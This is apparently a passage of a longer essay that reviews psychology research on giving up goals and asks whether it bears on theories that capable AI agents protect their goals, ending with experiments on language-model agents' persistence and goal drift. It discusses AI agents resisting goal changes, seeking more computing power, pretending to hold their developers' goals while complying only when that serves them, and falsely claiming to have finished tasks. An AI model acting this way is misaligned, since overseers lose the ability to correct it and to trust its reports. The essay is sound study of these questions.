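A blood test avoids the second problem. Miller and Wrosch (2007), in *You've Gotta Know When to Fold 'Em*, studied 90 girls aged 15 to 19 who were at high risk of depression. They measured C-reactive protein, a sign of inflammation, three times over a year. The level rose by 0.28 milligrams per litre among girls who found it hard to let go of goals and fell by 0.02 among girls who found it easy. All the levels were normal for healthy teenagers, so the difference would matter medically only if it continued for years. Miller and Wrosch still relied on the girls' own accounts of how they handled goals, and they called for studies that observe behaviour.

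Whether letting go of a goal helps may also depend on whether people find a new one. Among 58 older adults in the 2003 paper, emotional wellbeing was lowest in those who let go easily but had trouble finding new goals. Wrosch and colleagues suggest that some older people may be better off holding on to an unattainable goal than having nothing to pursue. Among younger adults, finding new goals went with better wellbeing mainly in those who had trouble letting go of old ones, perhaps because those who let go easily could assume they would find another goal later.

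### What 235 studies found

Riddell, Sedikides and colleagues (2025) combined 1,421 effect sizes from 235 studies in *A meta-analytic review and conceptual model of the antecedents and outcomes of goal adjustment*. Besides disengagement and reengagement, they examined flexibility, a general openness to changing one's goals, efforts or way of thinking to suit the circumstances. Most of the results on flexibility came from one questionnaire about how flexibly people adjust their goals.

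The table shows how strongly each tendency correlated with four kinds of outcome. Distress includes stress, anxiety and depression, while wellbeing includes life satisfaction and a sense of purpose. Impairment means poor physical or social functioning, such as burnout. Correlations in brackets were not reliably different from zero.

| | Disengagement | Reengagement | Flexibility |
|---|---|---|---|
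| Distress | −0.12 | −0.21 | −0.27 |
| Wellbeing | (−0.03) | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Impairment | 0.16 | (−0.15) | (−0.14) |
| Goal progress | −0.13 | (0.10) | 0.16 |

These relationships are modest. Someone in the upper half on disengagement has about a 46% chance of being in the upper half on distress, where 50% would mean no relationship. Someone in the upper half on reengagement has about a 58% chance of being in the upper half on wellbeing, and the figure for flexibility is 61%. Disengagement was somewhat more closely related to stress (r = −0.25) and anxiety (r = −0.21) than to depression (r = −0.14).

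Riddell and colleagues compare disengagement to a pressure release valve. Someone who gives up an impossible goal stops failing at it, so she may feel less stressed, but giving up doesn't provide something new to look forward to the way a new goal can. This explanation fits the results in the table well, although few of the studies tracked people through both steps.

The results for flexibility show that being open to change is quite different from giving up easily. Flexible people made more progress on their goals, and in the three studies that measured persistence, they were slightly more persistent (r = 0.09). Perhaps they waste less time on methods that don't work. If Ruth is flexible, she may drop a bad textbook sooner than her classmates but keep learning Portuguese longer than they do.

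People who disengaged from goals more easily tended to have more impairment, but this link only just reached statistical significance, and it disappeared when Riddell and colleagues looked only at experiments and studies that followed people over time. Poor health may also lead people to let go, as when someone with a bad knee gives up marathons. The researchers ran 48 tests across their two main sets of results without adjusting for the number, so two or three would look significant by chance even if none of the relationships were real.

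### Whether quitting makes people happier

Riddell and colleagues found no reliable relationship between letting go of goals and positive aspects of wellbeing, such as satisfaction with life. Their estimate was very slightly negative. The Neuroscience News headline about the research, *Quitting Impossible Goals May Actually Boost Wellbeing*, is therefore right only if "wellbeing" just means less distress.

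Curtin University's *Know when to fold 'em*, a press release about the same research, is more carefully worded. It links letting go of goals to lower stress, anxiety and depression, and links taking up new ones to wellbeing and life satisfaction. But it says that people who do both "restore" their wellbeing, which implies that the researchers saw wellbeing fall and then recover. Most of the studies measured people only once, so they couldn't have shown such a change.

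An earlier meta-analysis by Barlow, Wrosch and McGrath (2020) shows how the simpler claim could arise. It combined 421 effect sizes from 31 samples and found that disengagement went with a slightly better quality of life (r = 0.08), counting less distress as better quality of life. In separate analyses of distress and positive wellbeing, disengagement went with less distress (r = −0.12) but had almost no relationship with positive wellbeing (r = 0.02). Reengagement went with both less distress (r = −0.17) and more positive wellbeing (r = 0.24).

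These figures are very close to those of Riddell and colleagues. The agreement is less reassuring than it seems, because the two reviews presumably share many studies and both depend heavily on the Goal Adjustment Scale. In the newer review, 64% of the disengagement results and 77% of the reengagement results came from that scale.

*Individual differences in goal adjustment*, which compared three theories of how people adjust their goals, found a less favourable pattern. People who scored higher on disengagement had less positive emotion, lower self-esteem and less confidence in their abilities. People may sometimes give up because they have a low opinion of their chances in general, in which case a high score is not desirable.

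### Who lets go and who starts again

Riddell and colleagues also examined what predicts giving up a goal. People disengaged more when they were in an action crisis, the period of conflict that often precedes quitting (r = 0.36). Someone who is more torn than most has about a 62% chance of also being above average on disengagement. Seeing the situation as a threat (r = 0.42) and hearing that a goal was unsuitable (r = 0.45) were slightly more strongly related to disengagement, but each figure comes from only three studies. In two studies, negative feedback of a more general kind was associated with much less disengagement (r = −0.66). Perhaps people who hear that they are failing want to prove the critic wrong, while people who hear that a goal is wrong for them have a reason to look for another one, but five studies are weak support for this explanation.

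Personality and mood had no clear relationship with disengagement, but they were more closely related to reengagement, meaning finding new goals. Optimists (r = 0.41) and people in a good mood (r = 0.37) reengaged more, as did people who pursued goals for their own reasons (r = 0.22) and those who used mental contrasting, with or without if-then plans (r = 0.30).

The paper is inconsistent about whether things that make a goal less attractive or less attainable, including action crises, are associated with more reengagement or less. The relationship is negative in the main text but positive in the table of results, which gives a correlation of +0.11. The table is almost certainly right, because the relationship is also positive in the discussion and in a further analysis of experiments and longitudinal studies.

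Someone looking for a new goal often needs both a problem with the old one and some remaining enthusiasm. This may explain why the relationship is positive even though the things that help people pursue goals also went with more reengagement (r = 0.20). If Ruth hates her Portuguese class but still wants to get on with her partner's family, she has a reason to leave the class and a reason to try cooking instead.

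### How much weight the averages can bear

Riddell and colleagues rated the evidence overall as low to moderate quality, although they thought most of the individual studies were high quality. Only about 36% of the studies were experiments or followed people over time. The rest measured people's tendencies and wellbeing at the same time, so it is hard to tell whether letting go easily makes someone like Ruth calm or being calm helps her let go.

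There is some evidence that wellbeing comes before reengagement. Haase (2021) found that people with higher wellbeing later became better at taking up new goals, but not at letting go of old ones. Wellbeing and reengagement may each increase the other, since someone who feels well has more energy to start something, and starting something may make her feel better.

The main results changed little when Riddell and colleagues left out the studies that measured people only once. Disengagement was still associated with less distress (r = −0.12), and reengagement with more wellbeing (r = 0.29). This makes it less likely that the relationships appear only because people answered every question in the same mood. But following people over time doesn't rule out other causes. Having money, for example, could make it easier both to replace a lost goal and to be happy.

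Results also varied between studies. For disengagement and distress, about 92% of that variation came from real differences between the studies rather than chance, so the average correlation of −0.12 may apply to very few people. Barlow and her colleagues found that the pattern reversed in samples at risk of depression, where people who let go of goals more easily had slightly more depressive symptoms (r = 0.08). Letting go could therefore be bad advice for some of the people most likely to receive it.

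Studies with disappointing results may also be missing. Riddell and colleagues found signs of this for many of their results, including the links between disengagement and distress and between reengagement and wellbeing. They did not correct for it because different correction methods can give very different answers, so the true relationships may be weaker than the table suggests. They found no such sign for disengagement and positive wellbeing, where the average was already close to zero.

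### Better for Ruth, worse for her Portuguese

Giving up a goal may make people less distressed without serving that goal. Suppose Ruth has a 10% chance of ever speaking Portuguese well, and trying makes her miserable. If she quits, she sleeps better, but her chance falls to zero. Quitting may well be the right choice for her, but only because she also cares about things other than Portuguese. Someone who cared only about speaking Portuguese would value better sleep only if it helped her learn.

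The small negative correlation between disengagement and goal progress is unsurprising, since people who put less effort into their goals would be expected to make less progress. An exception is an impossible goal, because quitting can't reduce the chance of success. Wrosch and colleagues designed their theory for unattainable goals, but people often have to guess whether a goal is unattainable, and some guess wrong.

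Giving up a goal can still serve a higher one. For example, Ruth might get on better with her partner's family by cooking with his mother than by studying verbs. Riddell and colleagues cite experiments in which people often made more progress towards a broader aim after giving up an unattainable goal that served it. They also complain that researchers rarely make clear which level of goal they are measuring. The correlation of −0.13 could therefore combine data from people who lost something they wanted for its own sake and people who only changed how they pursued a higher goal.

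## Whether giving up goals shows that an agent is not a maximizer

Suppose Ruth stops learning Portuguese because she finds that cooking with her partner's mother is a better way to get on with the family. A maximizer, meaning an agent that always chooses the option with the highest expected value by one fixed standard, would have quit too. So before using human quitting as evidence about artificial agents, we need to know which kinds of quitting a maximizer would avoid.

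### How a maximizer quits

Suppose an agent has spent 50 points trying to win a prize worth 100. It now has a 10% chance of winning and would have to spend another 20 points to find out.

value of continuing = 10% × 100 − 20 = −10

A maximizer stops here, because stopping is worth 0 and continuing has an expected value below 0. The 50 points already spent are a sunk cost, so they don't affect the choice. It would continue only if its chance of success were above 20%, because a 20% chance of 100 points is worth 20 points, which is what it would still have to spend.

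People often carry on in such cases, as the experiments on sunk costs and the fishing-net game showed. An agent that never abandoned a failing task would therefore be less like a maximizer than one that did.

The calculation assumes that the agent has some other use for the 20 points. Ruth could spend a free evening with friends, so if she studies Portuguese instead, she gives up the chance to see them. An agent that cared only about this prize would have no reason to save its points, so it would spend them all for a 1% chance of winning. If a maximizer quits while success is still possible, it must have something better to do with its effort, but that may be another route to the same final goal. For example, a chess robot that resigns a lost game can use the time to play another.

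### Back to the argument from the human case

The argument from the human case is that people are capable general agents who readily drop goals, that such agents are not relentless, and that capability therefore doesn't require relentlessness. It is fairly safe to say that people are capable, although Omohundro and Bostrom were mainly thinking of agents far more capable than us.

People stop working on goals much more often than they decide to give one up, so it is only partly true that they drop goals readily.

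Dropping goals is weaker evidence that someone is not relentless, because a person can drop any number of subgoals and still refuse to revise the final goal those subgoals served.

The argument is also aimed at a stronger claim than the theorists made. Omohundro expects systems to have his drives unless something counteracts them, and Bostrom thinks many intelligent agents are likely to protect their final goals. One exception doesn't refute a claim about what usually happens, just as one healthy 95-year-old smoker doesn't show that smoking is safe. The world's roughly eight billion people are more like one exception than eight billion, because they all have much the same kind of brain.

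### What would count against the theory

Giving up a goal would be better evidence that a person is not a maximizer if the person had valued that goal for its own sake. Suppose Ruth valued her partner's family for their own sake and slowly stopped caring about them, though nothing else had changed. A maximizer would not normally choose such a change, but it could undergo one by accident, such as through a memory fault. We would also need to know whether Ruth would have tried to prevent the change.

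People don't seem to protect their current values consistently. Few of us take precautions against having different values at sixty, and some people move abroad or change careers knowing that it may change what they care about. But if a doctor offered Ruth an otherwise harmless pill that would make her indifferent to everyone she loves, she would almost certainly refuse it, even if the doctor promised that she wouldn't mind afterwards. She would be judging the change by the values she has now, which is how Bostrom expects an artificial agent to reason.

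Perhaps people let their values drift mainly because the drift is slow and hard to foresee. An agent that could foresee it might treat every such change as Ruth treats the pill. Or perhaps people don't mind some changes in what they want, in which case the human case is stronger evidence. Studies of quitting can't distinguish between these explanations unless researchers ask people what they expected to happen to their values and whether they tried to stop it.

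If people stopped when they had enough, even though they could have had more without giving up anything else, that would also be evidence against the theory.

### Stopping at "good enough"

Herbert Simon thought that people often look for an option that meets a standard, which he called the aspiration level, and stop when they find one. He later named this satisficing. *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (Simon, 1953) tries to describe rational choice by an organism with limited powers of calculation. The published version contrasts this with the "economic man" of traditional theory, who knows his options, has stable preferences and can work out which choice ranks highest.

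In Simon's example, someone selling a house might regard $15,000 as acceptable, anything above it as very satisfactory and anything below it as unsatisfactory. An offer of $16,000 is then as good as one of $25,000. Simon expected readers to object that any sensible seller would prefer $25,000. One of his answers was that offers often arrive one at a time, and the seller may have to accept or reject each before seeing the next.

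But a maximizer in that position would also set a minimum price. Suppose offers are equally likely to fall anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000, and waiting for another one costs $200. If someone offers $18,000, the next offer has a 20% chance of being better, by $1,000 on average. The average gain from waiting is 20% × $1,000 = $200, the same as the cost. A maximizer would therefore accept any offer above $18,000, and a neighbour watching the sale might think she was satisficing.

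We could tell the two apart by giving the seller both offers at once. A maximizer takes the higher one, whereas a pure satisficer takes whichever acceptable offer she considers first. Simon thought chess players behave like satisficers when they find a forced checkmate, because they generally play it without looking for another. But they lose nothing by stopping there, since another checkmate would be no better.

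Satisficing also takes much less calculation. Simon tried his approach on two chess combinations about eight moves long and found that he needed to explore only about 100 sequences of moves in each. He suggested that people sometimes satisfice in complicated situations, but his paper doesn't test how often.

An agent with a modest goal may still never stop. Bostrom's paperclip maker has a goal of only 32 paperclips, but it keeps counting them because each count makes it slightly more certain that it has the right number. It needs a rule for when to stop. Under one of Simon's rules, an agent accepts an option once the chance of an unsatisfactory result is low enough. Suppose the paperclip maker starts with a 10% chance of having the wrong number, and each count divides that chance by ten. If it accepts a 1% risk, it stops after one count, but if it maximizes its chance of being right and counting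 has no downside, it never stops.

Satisficers aren't always easily satisfied, either. Simon suggested that an agent's standard, or aspiration level, rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce. An agent that raised its standard after every success might keep wanting more as long as it kept succeeding. After a failure, an agent can lower its standard or search for new options, and Simon described organisms as more persistent the more they rely on searching. When Ruth can't find a good class nearby, she might settle for a mediocre one or try the next town.

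Simon's approach also allows for values with no common measure. Someone comparing jobs may care about salary, climate, prestige and how pleasant the work is, and accept the first job that meets a minimum on each. A maximizer would have to weigh these against one another, and might take a miserable job if the salary were high enough. An agent with a firm minimum for everything it cares about couldn't sacrifice everything else to a single goal. Firm minimums are probably the most useful thing satisficing could add to an account of human goals, because many people seem to have them, such as parents who wouldn't neglect their children for any promotion.

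### A utility function for every behaviour

A defender of the theory could reply that people are maximizers and that we have described their utility functions too narrowly. Perhaps Ruth's function also includes sleep, free evenings and not having to study verbs. We can make quitting the best choice by adding enough to the function.

The problem with this reply is that it works for any behaviour. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, discusses an argument by the AI researcher Rohin Shah that starts from an observation others had made earlier, that any behaviour maximizes some utility function. Even a creature that just twitches on the ground maximizes a function that gives 1 to whatever it actually does and 0 to everything else.

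We could write a function like this for Ruth, which assigns 1 to a life in which she studies Portuguese until 12 May and then stops, and 0 to any other life. If she had carried on until June, we would have written a different function. We couldn't use either function to predict what she will do next week, because we have to see what she does before we can write the function.

*What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, also published by AI Impacts, accepts this point. Showing that an agent maximizes something is therefore not enough to show that it pursues goals in any ordinary sense. *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls the argument technically sound but argues that it misses an important connection between having consistent preferences and pursuing goals.

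The reply removes most of the theory's predictions. If the twitching creature counts as a maximizer, then a maximizer might let people edit its goals or switch it off, since a utility function could assign 1 to exactly that behavior. A defender of the theory can claim that everyone is a maximizer, or that maximizers protect their goals and gather resources, but can't support both claims with the same definition.

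The theory that an agent maximizes utility can't predict anything unless it restricts what the utility function can be about. For example, we might assume that the agent cares about how the world turns out, judges outcomes by the same standard over time, and is concerned with the distant future as well as the next few minutes. Omohundro's traveller, who drives in circles between Memphis, New York and Chicago, is wasting her time if she wants to end up somewhere, but not if she just likes driving.

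With those restrictions, human behaviour can count as evidence again, and so can the behaviour of AI systems. But then we need a reason to expect AI systems to care mainly about outcomes. Mathematics alone can't provide one, so it has to come from facts about how people build, train and use these systems.

### When committed agents let go

If maximizers can quit and satisficers can persist, something else must determine how long an agent sticks with a goal. AI researchers had to think about this when they designed programs based on Bratman's idea that intentions resist reconsideration.

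Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), tried to state exactly when an agent may drop a goal. They wanted their theory to capture what Bratman had said about people, for example that they tend to try again after failing, and that they needn't intend every side effect they expect. Its central idea is the persistent goal. Cohen and Levesque say an agent has one if it meets two conditions:

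- It wants something to become true and believes that it isn't true yet.
- It won't drop the goal until it believes either that it has succeeded or that it never will.

If learning Portuguese were a persistent goal for Ruth, boredom would not be a reason to quit, and neither would a low chance of success unless she thought failure was certain. Cohen and Levesque call this fanatical commitment. They also describe a weaker kind that lets an agent quit under other conditions it has specified. For example, Ruth might be committed to learning Portuguese only for as long as she is with her partner.

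Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, made finer distinctions. BDI stands for beliefs, desires and intentions, which their theory treats as separate parts of an agent's state. They define three strategies for keeping an intention:

| Commitment | The agent keeps its intention until |
|---|---|
| Blind | it believes it has succeeded |
| Single-minded | it believes it has succeeded, or no longer believes success is possible |
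| Open-minded | it believes it has succeeded, or no longer has the goal |

Suppose Ruth intends to get a language certificate in June, but the school permanently withdraws it. If she were blindly committed, she would keep trying to get it. If she were single-minded, she would stop. She would also stop if she were open-minded, because in this theory an agent can't have a goal it believes is impossible. If the certificate were still available but Ruth no longer wanted it, she would stop only if she were open-minded.

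A blindly committed agent can drop an intention only once it believes it has succeeded. Rao and Georgeff also assume that no agent keeps an intention forever, so a blindly committed agent must eventually believe it has succeeded, whether or not it has. If the agent also has only true beliefs, it must actually succeed. Rao and Georgeff admit that such theorems are less useful than one would like, since they hold whether or not the agent acts on its intentions.

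None of these strategies compares the chance of success with the resources needed. In the example with the prize, a single-minded agent would spend the 20 points because it still has a 10% chance of winning. A maximizer would stop, because spending them loses 10 points on average. A highly committed agent and a maximizer can therefore make opposite choices, so people writing about relentless AI need to specify which they mean.

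Agents can also mix these strategies. Rao and Georgeff were particularly interested in an agent that is open-minded about its ends but single-minded about the means it has chosen. The cook who wouldn't give up on lasagne does roughly the opposite, keeping the end but being willing to change the means, as would the agents Bostrom expects.

Even open-minded commitment doesn't rule out resistance to change. It covers only what an agent does with an intention once the goal behind it is gone. Before then, the agent could still do everything in its power to stop anyone from removing the goal.

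### How often to reconsider

An agent that stops to reconsider may avoid wasted effort, but reconsidering takes time. Pollack and Ringuette (1990), in *Introducing The Tileworld*, built a simulation for studying this trade-off, in which a robot moves around a grid and earns points by filling holes that appear and disappear unpredictably. Researchers can adjust both the robot and its surroundings. Pollack and Ringuette suspected that no single strategy would be best in all surroundings.

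In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) used a simplified version of this world to compare levels of commitment. "Bold" robots finished their current plan before they reconsidered, while "cautious" ones reconsidered at every opportunity. The bold robots did better when the world changed slowly, because the cautious ones wasted time reconsidering plans that were still good. Cautious robots tended to do better when it changed quickly, because they noticed when a hole had disappeared and could take advantage of new ones. The results also depended on how much the robots knew and how reliably their actions worked.

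Whether an agent should stop to check on its goal depends on how fast the world changes. Suppose a robot needs 20 moves to reach a hole, and looking around halfway takes as long as two moves. If the hole has gone, looking saves the robot the remaining ten moves. In a slow world, where one hole in twenty disappears during the first half of the trip, looking saves half a move on average but takes as long as two, so the robot should keep going without looking. In a fast world, where half of them disappear, looking saves five moves on average, so the robot should look.

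If the robot could look around in a tenth of the time a move takes, it should do so even in the slow world. An agent that can reconsider quickly may therefore abandon failing tasks sooner than a person would, but that wouldn't make it more likely to change its final goal. The robots in Tileworld switched from hole to hole, but their goal was always to score points.

### Whether the human causes carry over

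People sometimes give up goals because they have calculated that they should, but also because they forget, get tired, become miserable, want other things or respond to other people. Some of these causes could affect artificial agents, though often in a different way.

Moshontz and Hoyle (2020), in *Resisting, Recognizing, and Returning*, argue that persisting with an everyday goal takes more than resisting the urge to give up. People also have to notice opportunities to work on the goal and return to it after interruptions. They often fail to do either because their attention is on something else. An AI agent that lost track of its instructions during a long task would fail in a similar way, but its developers would try to fix this fault, perhaps by giving the agent a written list of its goals.

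Physical tiredness has no direct counterpart in software, but computing power costs money. An operator can give an agent a budget and end the task when the money runs out. That shows only that the operator stopped the agent. If the agent counts computing as a cost, it may stop by itself, like the maximizer with a 10% chance. But if it cares only about finishing, a tight budget gives it a reason to look for more computing power.

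When people fail, distress can signal that a goal is going badly. It also gives them a reason to stop, since people who let go easily tend to be slightly less distressed. An artificial agent could get the same signal from a running estimate of its chances, without needing to feel anything. To have a similar reason to stop, it would have to want relief from something that continuing makes worse. A developer could build in a penalty for long, fruitless effort, but an agent won't necessarily have one.

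People also have needs that they can't put off forever. Ruth gets hungry and misses her friends, so she rarely spends a whole week on one thing. An AI agent could also have several objectives, such as finishing a task, being honest and not spending much of its user's money, and each would limit how much it sacrificed for the others. But if it combined them into a single score, it could still pursue that score relentlessly and resist changes to how much each objective counts. Having many goals, as people do, therefore doesn't show that an agent is willing to revise them.

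The social consequences of giving up a goal mostly discourage people from doing it. Holton and colleagues point out that abandoning a shared plan can damage a person's reputation and make others less willing to work with her later. An artificial agent that depended on people or other agents might keep its commitments for the same reason. But other people can also persuade someone to give up a goal, and people were more likely to disengage when told that a goal was unsuitable for them. The nearest counterpart in an artificial agent is a willingness to accept correction from its users. Developers would have to produce this willingness, whereas most children acquire some of it by growing up among other people.

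Of the reasons people give up goals, the effort a goal takes and competition from other goals would carry over most easily to AI agents, and a maximizer could also give up a goal for either reason. Forgetting is more likely to disappear as agents become more capable. The causes that would most distinguish an agent from a maximizer, such as openness to persuasion about what to want, depend most on how people build the agent.

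### Grace's doubts about maximizers

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, questions whether capable AI systems will be much like maximizers. She thinks no real agent, including any person, is a true maximizer, because always finding the best action takes more computation than any physical system can do. She calls systems that push towards a goal without being true maximizers "pseudo-agents", which range from thermostats to a system that would buy up research and build a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees.

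She imagines a house-tidying robot made of a huge number of if-then rules, such as "if body is in hallway, move North". The robot could keep a house tidy without ever looking for a strange new way to do so, and it would have no tendency to turn itself into a better maximizer. Ruth's plan to open her app whenever she sits down on the train works a little like one of these rules, but Ruth can also stop and make a new plan, while the robot could do only what its rules covered.

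Grace also doubts that customers would want extreme maximizers. If these systems cause trouble whenever their goals differ slightly from their users' goals, people have a reason to buy something more predictable. She notes that employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's success in unexpected ways.

Omohundro argued that an agent would remove inconsistencies from its own preferences. Grace accepts that there may be some pressure to do this, but nobody knows how strong it is, and a repair might not remove the inconsistency. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears and prefers pears to apples. It notices a problem with oranges and pears, and decides to value them equally. Its preferences are still circular, because it prefers apples to bananas, now values bananas and pears equally, and prefers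 pears to apples.

A maximizer may also care only about the near future. Someone who mainly wants to win the timed chess game in front of her shouldn't spend her time raising money for better chess lessons. Grace concludes that an agent needs long-term goals before it has much reason to gather resources on a large scale.

Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, reply that Grace's objections have answers elsewhere or no longer apply if we change the argument slightly. Their version calls a system goal-directed if it fairly reliably achieves some objective, and doesn't mention maximizers. They expect people to build such systems because people want difficult things done. A robot can tidy a house with familiar methods, but a system that reliably does something nobody has ever managed must find a new method, and many new methods could involve gaining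 resources or manipulating people.

This answers Grace's point about definitions, and it makes it less relevant that people give up goals. To do harm in this way, a system would only have to pursue a goal long enough to find a dangerous solution, not forever. However, Jenner and Treutlein say their view of which objectives are hard enough to be dangerous rests on intuition rather than precise estimates.

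*Cruxes in Katja Grace's Counterarguments* argues instead that although people might build pseudo-agents at first, the most capable systems will probably come from AI that repeatedly modifies itself. Such a system would either keep cycling through the same changes or stop when it found nothing left to fix, and by then its preferences would be consistent. Short-sighted systems might not stay short-sighted, because any long-term aims they had could grow stronger with each round of changes.

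Much then depends on whether AI systems improve by rapidly rewriting themselves. *Cruxes* concedes that if many pseudo-agents gradually built their successors instead, demand for trustworthy and reliable systems might favour less agency. The argument about self-modification also has a gap, because an agent with perfectly consistent preferences could still prefer to do as its users say or to follow a set of rules. Consistency wouldn't by itself make it chase a distant outcome.

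### What training rewards

Grace guessed in 2022 that the training methods of the time produced something more like her rule-following robot than a maximizer, though she noted that the systems of the time weren't the main concern. Developers have since trained AI systems by rewarding them for successful outcomes, which strengthens the case that training produces maximizers.

Suppose a developer gives an agent 1 point for finishing a task and nothing for failing or stopping. If the agent has a 10% chance of finishing, continuing earns 0.1 points on average and stopping earns 0. Training therefore favours continuing, however poor the odds. If the developer deducts 0.2 points for the extra work, continuing earns −0.1 points on average and training favours stopping. If the developer deducts nothing but gives the agent 0.3 points for reporting honestly that it is stuck, the agent earns more on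 average by reporting whenever its chance of finishing is below 30%.

Developers can make an agent more or less persistent by changing what they reward, without making it more or less capable. Competition might lead them to make agents more persistent, since customers want agents that finish difficult jobs. The cost of computing gives them a reason to make agents less persistent, and so do customers who don't want an agent to spend hours on an impossible task.

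Developers can also reward an agent for stopping when told to, or for accepting a new goal. If this works as they intend, the agent won't try to protect its old goals from change. But Grace mentions that training might accidentally produce a system that understands its situation and only pretends to have the goals its developers want. Such a system would also stop when told to, for as long as it expected to gain by doing so. Developers who saw an agent stop then couldn't tell which kind they had, just as someone who sees that Ruth has left her Portuguese class can't tell whether she has stopped caring about the language or is waiting for next term.

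## How language-model agents persist and give up

A language model is a program that learns to predict text from a very large number of examples. Developers then train it to follow instructions. It becomes an agent when someone connects it to tools, such as a web browser, and lets it take a series of steps towards a goal.

Omohundro and Bostrom expect agents to protect lasting goals of their own, but experiments on language models mostly measure persistence with assigned tasks. Suppose Ruth asks an agent to find her a Portuguese class. If it is still searching hours later, it is persisting with an assigned task. If she asks it the next day to find a cooking course instead, and it secretly keeps looking for Portuguese classes, it would seem attached to a lasting goal of its own.

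### Models in the fishing game

In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) gave five models a text version of the fishing-net game, in which people tend to stay too long with the creature they have chosen. Each model played 40 games of 300 turns. On every turn it received the rules, a record of its earlier choices, the contents of its net and the three offers, and then named a creature. Four were general-purpose models from 2025. Researchers had trained the fifth, Centaur, on psychology experiments to predict what people do.

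The indifference point is again the number of turns that switching must save for even odds, and an ideal player's is zero.

| Player | Average indifference point | Nets filled | Chose the best alternative when switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.17 | 38.6 | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.49 | 39.0 | 97% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.67 | 34.1 | 90% |
| GPT-5 | 4.55 | 36.7 | 94% |
| Centaur | −1.68 | 20.1 | 82% |
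| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | too few switches to calculate | fewer than any person | – |

If switching from crab to fish would save four turns, the average person, Gemini and Qwen would probably switch, but GPT-5 would probably stick with crab. Centaur often switched even when this meant taking at least one extra turn, which is odd for a model designed to behave like people. It also often gave answers that weren't among the options, so the researchers had to ask it again.

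Claude switched once in 10 of its 40 games and never in the other 30. The order of the creatures on the list changed every turn, so it wasn't just naming the first one. Claude was extremely persistent in pursuing a subgoal, at the expense of the goal in its instructions, which was to score as many points as possible. It scored badly because it wouldn't switch, whereas a maximizer with that goal would have switched often.

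Players can also have similar indifference points for different reasons. Qwen's was close to the human average, but it filled fewer nets, and Molinaro and colleagues think it was generally playing poorly. Gemini resembled people on all three measures, but the human data are public, so it may have seen them in training and learned to imitate them.

People may persist partly because they pay more attention to their chosen creature. The models were given a complete written record and no pictures, so a model with a human-like bias may have it for another reason. Molinaro and colleagues set GPT-5's reasoning to the minimum in their main experiment, so it probably did little reasoning before it answered. Newer models, or the same models with more reasoning, might play differently.

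### When models choose the goal

That main experiment comes closer to testing whether a model becomes attached to a goal it chose itself. Players tried to brew potions by putting two or four ingredients in the right order, and for 144 rounds they could choose which of six potions to attempt. Molinaro and colleagues compared 175 people with 50 runs of each model.

People chose the same potion as in the previous round 54% of the time and gradually learned several recipes. GPT-5, Claude and Qwen repeated their choice 93% or 94% of the time. GPT-5 had usually found a recipe that worked, and it brewed its chosen potion correctly in 87% of rounds. Claude mostly kept choosing the same potion even though it succeeded in only 7% of rounds.

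GPT-5 kept repeating a choice that easily succeeded, while Claude kept repeating one that failed, so their repeated choices alone don't show that they were equally determined. Claude's favourite potion was also first on the list in every run, so Claude may have chosen it more for its position than for the potion itself. When the researchers replaced potions with acrobatic moves and kept the rules the same, Claude's success rate rose to 45%.

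Molinaro and colleagues also had a newer model, GPT-5.4, play on a website like the one people had used. The model tended to repeat both its potion and its ingredients whether or not they had worked, and it succeeded in 27% of rounds on average. A person who did this might seem stubborn, or might not be paying attention.

The models chose these goals, but only from a short menu in a game someone else had set up. The experiment doesn't show whether a model would still try to brew its potion after the game ended, or would object if someone took that potion off the menu.

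### Stopping before the job is done

Other agents stop too early. *Push Your Agent* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces PushBench, a set of tests of whether agents keep working until they have completed a requested number of items. An agent might have to search a software project for 100 different items that match a description, while a separate program checks each one it submits. The researchers kept the individual items fairly easy so that failures would mostly reflect poor persistence rather than lack of skill.

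Two commercial coding agents, Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6 and Codex CLI running GPT-5.4, completed many of the tasks that asked for 50 items, but each completed only three of the nine that asked for 100. Giving them a checklist didn't help.

An agent can fail such a task by stopping early, by claiming to have finished when it hasn't, or by submitting the same items over and over until it runs out of steps. To separate these problems, Cai and colleagues varied the software that carries out a model's decisions. The standard version let the agent stop whenever it liked. A second version refused to let it stop before it had enough items. A third also kept track of what the agent had already submitted and searched, and steered it away from repeats. In one of the two agent frameworks they tested, the models completed these shares of 36 tasks:

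| Model | Standard | Can't stop early | Can't stop early, with tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 3% | 8% | 72% |
| GPT-4.1 | 31% | 33% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 31% | 47% | 69% |

The second version helped GPT-5.4 somewhat and the other agents very little, though it should have solved most of the problem if the agents had failed mainly by quitting. Tracking helped much more, which suggests that they failed mainly because they lost track of what they had done. With the standard software, 88% of GPT-4.1 mini's submissions were repeats, so it kept working but made hardly any progress.

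Just as Ruth can forget her homework without giving up Portuguese, an agent can lose track of its work without giving up on finding 100 items. So a low score on PushBench doesn't mean an agent gives up easily.

The researchers also tested agents on small tasks, such as correcting a record. No agent completed any of them with either of the first two versions of the software. With tracking, the models completed 50%, 29% and 25% of the tasks, and the weakest model did best. Each figure comes from only 24 tasks, so the differences between models may be partly due to chance.

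All the PushBench tasks had a step limit, and some agents failed because they reached it, not because they gave up.

### Drifting away from an assigned goal

An agent can also finish its work but gradually shift to a different goal while doing it, which researchers call goal drift. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied this by having four models manage an imaginary investment fund. They used each model's system prompt, the standing instructions it reads first, to assign it the goal of either maximizing profits or minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. They then gave the model news articles and emails that favoured the other goal but did not instruct it to switch.

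The researchers compared how much of its budget a model invested in suitable stocks with and without this pressure. If a model invested 80% in them without pressure and 60% with it, then

goal drift = 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2.

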